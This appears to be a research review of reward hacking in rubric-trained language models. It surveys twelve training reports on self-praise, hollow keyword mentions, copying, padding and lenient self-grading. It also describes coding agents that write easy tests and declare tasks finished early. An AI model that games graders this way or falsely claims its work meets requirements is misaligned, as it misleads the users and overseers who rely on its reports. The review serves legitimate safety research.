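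The gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97 in all four runs. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the gap came closest to zero partway through training, then leveled off or widened again. With GPT-OSS-120B, it kept shrinking until the final checkpoint. In the medical runs with the weak grader, the gap and the panel's score peaked at the same step for the 7B and 14B policies, and 75 steps apart for the 32B policy.

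A developer could use this gap to decide when to stop training. Across the three sizes, stopping where the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score on a 100-point scale. Stopping where the training grader's score was highest would have lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points. The benefit is small because the panel's score mostly leveled off in these runs instead of collapsing.

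The comparison is useful only if the answers written with the rubric are good. In both runs with the weak grader, the panel scored those answers between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science throughout training. Longer answers don't explain the pattern. Medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak grader and 2.8 times with the strong one, yet it was with the weak grader that the gap stopped shrinking.

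The gap is a single number for the whole policy, so it can show that learning has stalled but not which criteria the grader wrongly credits, or why. A policy that stopped improving for some other reason could produce the same signal.

The gap also can't reveal a badly written rubric. If a criterion only requires the word "whiplash", a policy that reads the rubric can satisfy it with a bare mention. As the policy learns to write that mention without seeing the rubric, the gap shrinks, just as it would if the policy were learning something useful. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap was still shrinking near the final checkpoint, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained policy's.

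### Checking whether the content is there

MetaRubric, the training method that Fan and Yoon published in October 2026, checks individual criteria during training. It targets Vacuous Credit, the credit for absent content described earlier. The amount in one answer is

$$v=\frac{1}{P}\sum_k w_k\,m_k\,e_k$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if the grader marks criterion $k$ met, $e_k$ is 1 if the required content is entirely missing, and $P$ is the number of available points. The sum covers only criteria that require specific information or an action. If asking the stent patient for a location is worth 5 of 20 points, and the grader credits an answer that never asks, $v$ is 0.25.

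This measures hollow credit more directly than the exploitation rate does, because it leaves out answers that supply part of the required content. It still includes credit for content that the answer never names. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with ordinary graders, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger models fell. A stronger model audited the answers and found Vacuous Credit throughout training. The paper calls it persistent but doesn't claim that it grew.

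MetaRubric's grader scores each criterion separately for satisfaction, coverage and support, and counts only the lowest score. For the stent patient, a lenient grader might give 0.8 for satisfaction because the answer discusses regional differences. But the answer never asks for a location, so coverage should be 0 and the criterion earns nothing. An answer that gives the wrong sample size has full coverage but little support.

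The separate scores only help if they are accurate. One model assigns all three in the same call, so if it wrongly detects a question about the patient's location, it may give high scores for both satisfaction and coverage. The deletion test used the ordinary grading prompt, so it doesn't show how many of the surviving awards a separate coverage score would have prevented. Coverage also depends on what the criterion requires. If it only calls for "considering" the patient's location, a remark about regional guidelines may deserve full marks. The method therefore also rewrites vague criteria during training.

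For open-ended tasks, MetaRubric adds a reward that doesn't rely on the grader's judgment. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reads the policy's response and uses it to answer multiple-choice questions about facts the response should contain. The policy earns the reward when the small model chooses correctly. If a question listed four possible sample sizes, a response that stated the number would help the small model choose, but "The sample size is an important consideration" wouldn't.

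Fan and Yoon used similar questions to evaluate the trained policies on HealthBench-Hard. Guessing would score 25 percent.

| Policy | Untrained | Ordinary GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.5% | 31.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.2% | 32.9% | 36.1% |
| Gemma-e2b | 32.7% | 33.6% | 36.9% |

Ordinary rubric training raised the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 to 2.7 points, so it made few additional facts recoverable. MetaRubric did better, but it had trained on questions of this type. Each result comes from a single run, and the accuracies are low enough that the small model's limited reading ability may hide some of the improvement.

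A policy could still score well on this check by listing correct facts without explaining or connecting them. The small model would find the right sample size in a bare list as easily as in an argument about whether the study was large enough.

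## How often training reports from 2024 to 2026 document the behavior

The researchers who measured undeserved credit were looking for it. Most people who train a model on rubrics are trying to improve the model, and report a shortcut only if they happen to notice it. Of twelve reports on such training, one describes something close to a model mentioning a criterion without meeting it, and none gives a frequency for this behavior. Seven describe only other ways of exploiting the reward.

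### What the count covers

The twelve reports come from a short list of well-known papers on rubric and checklist training and a few searches of preprints and the web. The search was not systematic, and many papers on rubric training are missing. The reports date from July 2025 to October 2026.

The sample contains no training reports from 2024 and no system cards from any year. System cards are the documents in which large laboratories describe how they tested a new model. The search didn't target either group, so their absence isn't evidence about what developers saw in 2024 or what large laboratories know. There may be few reports of the behavior from 2024 anyway, since *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* dates the growth of AI feedback in training, from which rubrics emerged, to late 2024 and 2025.

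Each report belongs to one of four classes. A "measured" report counts cases in which a trained model's answers get credit for content they don't supply. A "described" report describes such cases without counting them. An "other exploit" report covers only a different way of raising the reward, and a "none" report names no particular exploit. The classes are based on each report's own account of its training, so sample answers in an appendix could move some reports to another class.

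### Overviews in place of answers

Only one report, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, is in the "described" class. In its early experiments, models sometimes wrote overviews of their responses instead of the responses. For example, a model asked for a cover letter might explain that the letter will open with the applicant's experience and close with a request for an interview, which would mention every item in the checklist without providing a letter.

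The scoring method may have made this easier. The grader scored each checklist item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores, so an overview could earn partial credit on every item even if the grader rated none of them fully met.

The paper describes the overviews in one sentence and gives no figures for how common they were before or after the researchers added a general requirement, with the maximum weight of 100, to every checklist.

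The researchers also point out that Sun and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2023 with reward models that follow written instructions, and dealt with it by adding three fixed instructions. The behavior may therefore be older than rubric training.

### Self-praise

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes training Rubicon-preview on writing, emotional conversation and instruction following, with more than 10,000 rubrics but just over 5,000 training examples. Early in training, the model learned to exploit specific criteria "without genuine improvement". That phrase could cover mentioning a criterion without meeting it, but it doesn't identify what the model wrote.

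In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) credit Huang and colleagues with discovering "self-praising" and give the example of a response that calls its own advice the most relevant. Graders often believed such claims.

To stop the exploitation, Huang and colleagues examined responses with unusually high rewards, sorted the tricks they found into recurring patterns, and wrote a separate rubric against them. Their framework allows a failure on such a rubric to cancel the rest of the reward. They applied the rubric in all later stages of training, and training ran for longer without sudden jumps in reward.

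Benchmark scores for the finished model don't show whether hollow mentions remained, since a model can lose points on instruction-following tests for many reasons. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that Rubicon-preview scored 8.6 points above its starting model on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, but 2.7 points below it on IFEval and 2.2 points below it on IFBench, which both test instruction following. Huang and colleagues had also measured a small drop on IFEval, but gains of 4.5 and 6.1 points on two other instruction-following tests.

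Self-praise also appeared in a Meta project, *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. In early experiments, the model added statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric, one requiring a clean response without artifacts such as long self-evaluations and the other requiring a complete last sentence. When they left these criteria out, the model tended to produce the artifacts or overlong responses again. They judged this by reading examples and give no rates.

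The reward in this project may have favored self-praise over bare keyword mentions. A response earned 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a hollow sentence aimed at one criterion earned nothing unless the grader also passed all the others. A claim that the whole response is perfect might sway the grader on every criterion. He and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they compared the all-or-nothing reward with one based on the share of criteria met.

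Training with the all-or-nothing reward led to an average benchmark score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 for rewarding the share of criteria met. The benchmark also gives credit only when a response meets every criterion, which favors the all-or-nothing reward. On multi-turn conversations, rewarding the share of criteria met scored higher, 64.4 to 56.4. He et al. report an average of 55.7 for an equal mixture of the two rewards, but its three category scores average only 52.8, which would put it last.

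The strongest evidence on self-praise comes from Wang and colleagues. When they regraded self-praising answers, the scores fell by roughly half. Late in one of their runs, all eight responses to a prompt received full credit in 41.2 percent of groups, so the rubric scores in those groups could no longer be used to tell a complete answer from one that only claimed to be complete.

### Copying, extra detail and a grader that always agrees

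Three reports describe exploits that have little to do with self-praise. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to search the web and write research reports with citations. One way to exploit the reward was to copy retrieved text word for word, because a copied sentence is certain to match its citation. This is almost the opposite of a bare keyword mention, because the content is present but the model didn't write it.

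Their method revises the rubrics during training. At each step, a language model reads the policy's latest responses and writes new criteria, including negative ones for undesirable behavior such as copying. The method then drops any new criterion on which every response gets the same score. If every response to a prompt met a new criterion through the same hollow mention, the method would drop that criterion and stop rewarding the mention. But a negative criterion against hollow mentions would appear only if the model writing the criteria identified them as a fault.

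In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the same model as the grader. Plans grew much longer in early experiments, so the researchers penalized any plan over 750 words. Even with that limit, the training grader's scores kept rising after about step 120, while scores from a stronger grader, Claude 4 Sonnet, began to diverge. The later plans contained more superfluous details, which the researchers suspect fooled the training grader. They used the model from step 100 for their main results.

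Adding superfluous detail is a different fault from naming a requirement without developing it, but one of their experiments bears on the difference. For each rubric item, their grader must list which of seven guidelines the relevant part of the plan violates, and the item counts only if the list is empty. The guidelines call for a detailed, specific solution and a well-justified rationale, so a bare mention should fail.

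In a test with a smaller model, the researchers removed the guidelines and had the grader check only whether the plan addressed each item. Claude 4 Sonnet judged 12.0 percent of items satisfied before training, 19.8 percent after training without the guidelines, and 29.7 percent after training with them. Rewarding plans for merely addressing each item therefore produced less than half the improvement. Some of the difference probably arises because Claude 4 Sonnet applied the same guidelines, which favors the model trained with them.

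In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), Dash, Clavier and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of checklist items its answers met. In one version, the model graded its own answers while its parameters were changing, and it raised its reward more by grading leniently than by writing better answers. It eventually approved almost every item in every response. Its score on IFEval, which checks answers with fixed rules, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent by step 400.

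This resembles an extreme case of the lenient grading in the bakery example, but when the grader approves everything, the policy can earn reward without even mentioning a requirement. Dash and colleagues also show mathematically that averaging many separate verdicts can cancel random grading errors, but that a longer checklist can't correct the errors of a grader that systematically approves incomplete answers.

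### Reports that name no exploit

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) discusses reward gaming in general terms. In its method, a model compares two responses, writes criteria based on their differences, and scores each criterion from −2 to 2 according to which response does better. This might reduce the reward for mentioning a topic without explaining it. A yes/no grader can pass both an explanation of a drug interaction and a sentence that only names it, but a grader comparing the two has to decide which is better. A bare mention could still beat a response that omits the topic.

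Yu and colleagues also write that policies tend to hack their rewards. The faults they name are repetitive text and answers in the wrong language, and they describe no case that resembles a hollow mention.

*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small run in which Qwen3-4B trained for 50 steps on prompts from AdvancedIF. The number of validation responses with a perfect rubric score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, and the average length fell by 33 percent, from 1,097 to 733 tokens. In most other studies, responses grew longer. The drop in length makes heavy padding unlikely, but it doesn't rule out hollow mentions, because a model can shorten a response by naming something instead of explaining it.

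In *Check Your Work*, Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on checklists, giving more weight to items that distinguish between responses. The abstract reports an 11.8 percent improvement in win rate on a chat benchmark and mentions no exploit. Abstracts rarely have room for such details, so the paper remains unclassified.

### The twelve reports side by side

| Date | Report | Model and tasks | What the authors describe | Class |
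|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* | Qwen2.5-7B, instruction following | Overviews of the response instead of the response | Described |
| Aug. 2025 | Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, writing and conversation | Exploiting specific criteria without real improvement | Other exploit |
| Oct. 2025 | Rezaei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, general and expert questions | Self-praise (from earlier work), unnecessary information | Other exploit |
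| Nov. 2025 | He and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick, instruction following | Claims that the response meets all requirements | Other exploit |
| Nov. 2025 | Shao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, research reports | Copying sources word for word | Other exploit |
| Dec. 2025 | Goel and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, research plans | Longer plans, superfluous details | Other exploit |
| Feb. 2026 | Jia and colleagues | Open-ended tasks | Reward gaming in general | None |
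| Mar. 2026 | *Autorubric* | Qwen3-4B, instruction following | No exploit | None |
| May 2026 | Dash and colleagues | Instruction following | A self-grading model that approves everything | Other exploit |
| May 2026 | Yu and colleagues | Questions about images | Reward hacking in general | None |
| July 2026 | Cook and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, chat | No exploit in the abstract | Unclassified |
| Oct. 2026 | Wang and colleagues | RubricHub tasks | Claims of correctness or of meeting the rubric | Other exploit |

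Five other studies trained models specifically to examine or reduce undeserved reward, so counting them with the rest would make the behavior seem more widely reported than it is.

| Date | Study | Model and tasks | What the authors describe | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Mahmoud and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, medicine and science | Credit for a relevant topic without the required claim | Measured |
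| June 2026 | *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking* | Qwen3-4B, instruction following and medicine | Planted rewards for certain words, self-praise and other features | Other exploit |
| Aug. 2026 | Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, medicine and science | Repeated headers and placeholder lists, credit that a stronger grader rejects | Described |
| Sept. 2026 | *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Qwen3-4B, medicine and other fields | Easy criteria that make up for a missed critical one | Other exploit |
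| Oct. 2026 | Fan and Yoon | Qwen3-8B, medicine | Credit for absent content | Measured |

Both "measured" entries are approximate because each measure also includes some credit unrelated to bare mentions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured the reward for naming an item, but it used edited answers from an untrained model, so it didn't count how often a trained model does this.

### Coding agents that guess what the grader wants

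Fu, a developer, gives a related account in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, describing agents that reasoned about which tests an evaluation would probably run, wrote a few easy tests of their own, and declared the task finished as soon as those passed. They left unusual inputs untested and did not meet the real requirement. Agents that prepared documents similarly guessed what the user roughly expected and handed over work that barely met it.

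Fu recounts an example from Google DeepMind in which an agent writes a test that a function returns an empty list when given one, then writes a function that always returns an empty list. The test is correct, and the code passes it without doing anything useful.

Fu doesn't call the agents' behavior reward hacking, because they didn't tamper with the tests or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Mention without fulfillment is similar in this respect. A policy that can't see the rubric also has to guess what the grader will check, and it may make an answer look as if it meets a requirement without doing the work. But Fu's agents stopped too early, while criterion-stuffing usually makes answers longer.

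The account isn't in the tables because it names no model, gives no count, and doesn't link the behavior to training on rubrics. It does quote Anthropic's model card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which uses the term "agentic laziness" for models that stop early, give incomplete answers or cut corners. The term could cover a token section written in place of real work, but it is much broader than that.

Fu also cites research by OpenAI and Apollo Research on "reward seeking", in which a model infers what its grader rewards and acts on that. In a coding run without safety training, this tendency grew as training continued, even when it conflicted with what the user wanted. If the same happens in rubric training, a model could learn to guess likely criteria, but none of the twelve reports tests for that.

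### Why developers may not notice or name it

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* lists failures that developers of rubric-trained models have reported. It names length bias, self-praise and a flattering tone, then refers generally to other ways of exploiting the grader. It doesn't name keyword mention, even though it cites Mahmoud and colleagues, who had found that graders accept a mention of a relevant topic in place of the required claim.

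One likely reason is that mentioning a topic without explaining it looks like covering it. In an answer about neck pain, "Whiplash is common after a collision" seems relevant, while "This is a perfect response" is obviously out of place. Readers only notice that the explanation is missing if they know what the answer should have explained.

Human experts can also miss when a plan only touches on a rubric item. Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts and gave them 45 minutes to compare each pair of plans. The experts generally marked an item satisfied if the plan addressed it, "even if imperfectly". By that standard, the trained model's plans satisfied 79.8 percent of items and the untrained model's plans satisfied 73.8 percent, but neither figure measures how many items the plans only touched on.

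The same experts preferred the trained plans overall in 70 percent of comparisons, but in only 43.7 percent when judging how clear the plans were to carry out. That question covered vagueness and claims without proper specification, so it was the most likely to reveal items that a plan mentioned but did not develop. The experts also rated the trained plans as more complex. Goel and colleagues suspect that these results reflect the training grader's limited ability to reward cost efficiency.

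In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, a user wants to test for carbon dioxide, and a response earns 9 points if it "mentions limewater turning milky". Two responses earn the points, but one adds an unnecessary remark about what happens in acid, which the researchers use to show what the rubric misses. The sentence "Limewater turning milky is a well-known sign" would also earn the 9 points, even though it doesn't tell the user to bubble the gas through limewater. A check for grading errors wouldn't flag that sentence, because the criterion only requires a mention.

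Researchers may also observe the behavior but classify it under another name. Shan and Shao's survey presents the results of Mahmoud and colleagues as "verbosity exploitation", but its description includes disclaimers that satisfy safety criteria "without genuine safety reasoning". Such disclaimers lack substance regardless of their length. In the physics answer that Wang and colleagues discuss, the model wrote that the final distribution "is derived" but did not show the derivation. They treat this as a false claim of correctness, but it is also a mention without fulfillment, so their report could reasonably move to the "described" class.

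Developers' methods for finding exploits work better for self-praise than for hollow mentions. Wang and colleagues searched for telltale phrases, which works for self-praise because a claim to have met every criterion uses similar words in physics and in medicine, but a hollow mention uses the same subject vocabulary as a good answer. Huang and colleagues started from unusually high rewards, which self-praise can produce by raising the marks on many criteria at once. A hollow mention that satisfies one of 30 equally weighted criteria adds only about 3 points out of 100, and a gradual accumulation of such mentions looks like ordinary progress.

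If the training grader also does the evaluation, a developer will see progress even if the gains come from keyword mentions. A grader that accepts "Diet is an important consideration with warfarin" during training will probably accept it in the final test. The *Autorubric* run appears to use one grader for both purposes, so its nine additional perfect scores could include credit that another grader would not give. Goel and colleagues noticed the divergence in their run only because they had a second, stronger grader.

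*CARE* (2026), a method that rewrites rubrics during training, counts a response as reward hacking if its rubric score is high but its true quality is well below that of another response with a similar score. This definition could catch an answer full of mentions that lack substance, provided that the quality judge doesn't make the same mistakes as the grader.

In some tasks, a mention is all the user wants, so there is little keyword-stuffing to notice. Four of the twelve reports concern instruction following. In an example from Dash and colleagues, one of a prompt's three requirements is that the response mention Paris, and writing "Paris" fully meets it. The behavior should be easier to find in medicine or science, where criteria more often require an explanation or a decision. Mahmoud and colleagues measured it in those fields.

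### Why one report in twelve is not a rate

The count measures how often developers report the behavior, and very different rates of the behavior itself could produce the same count. If all twelve models had learned to mention keywords without substance, but each team had only a one-in-twelve chance of noticing and describing it, one report on average would mention it. One report would also mention it if only one model had learned the behavior and its developers were certain to report it.

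A report also doesn't show how serious the problem was. The overviews in the checklist experiments appeared "sometimes", which could mean in a handful of responses or in thousands.

The count could also overstate the problem in finished models. The checklist researchers and He and colleagues both describe early experiments, and both changed their criteria afterward. Goel and colleagues chose a version of their model from before the two graders diverged. The count includes developers who found and removed a shortcut but not those who never looked for one.

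Counting every paper that mentions the problem would overstate how often it has been observed, because many repeat the same few observations. *RubricArmor* (2026), on repairing rubrics before training, states that policies learn to satisfy "the letter of a rubric" while overall quality declines, but it cites Mahmoud and colleagues for this. Rezaei and colleagues likewise take their account of self-praise from Huang and colleagues.

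General descriptions of the behavior can sound closer to hollow mention than the cases they are based on. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, discusses policies that satisfy rubric criteria superficially and presents DR Tulu's negative criteria as one remedy. The example in the DR Tulu paper, however, is copying sources. The survey's other remedy, from StitchCUDA, combines the rubric with a reward for code that runs, so superficial compliance earns nothing if the code fails. That works for programs, but no comparable test exists for most medical advice.
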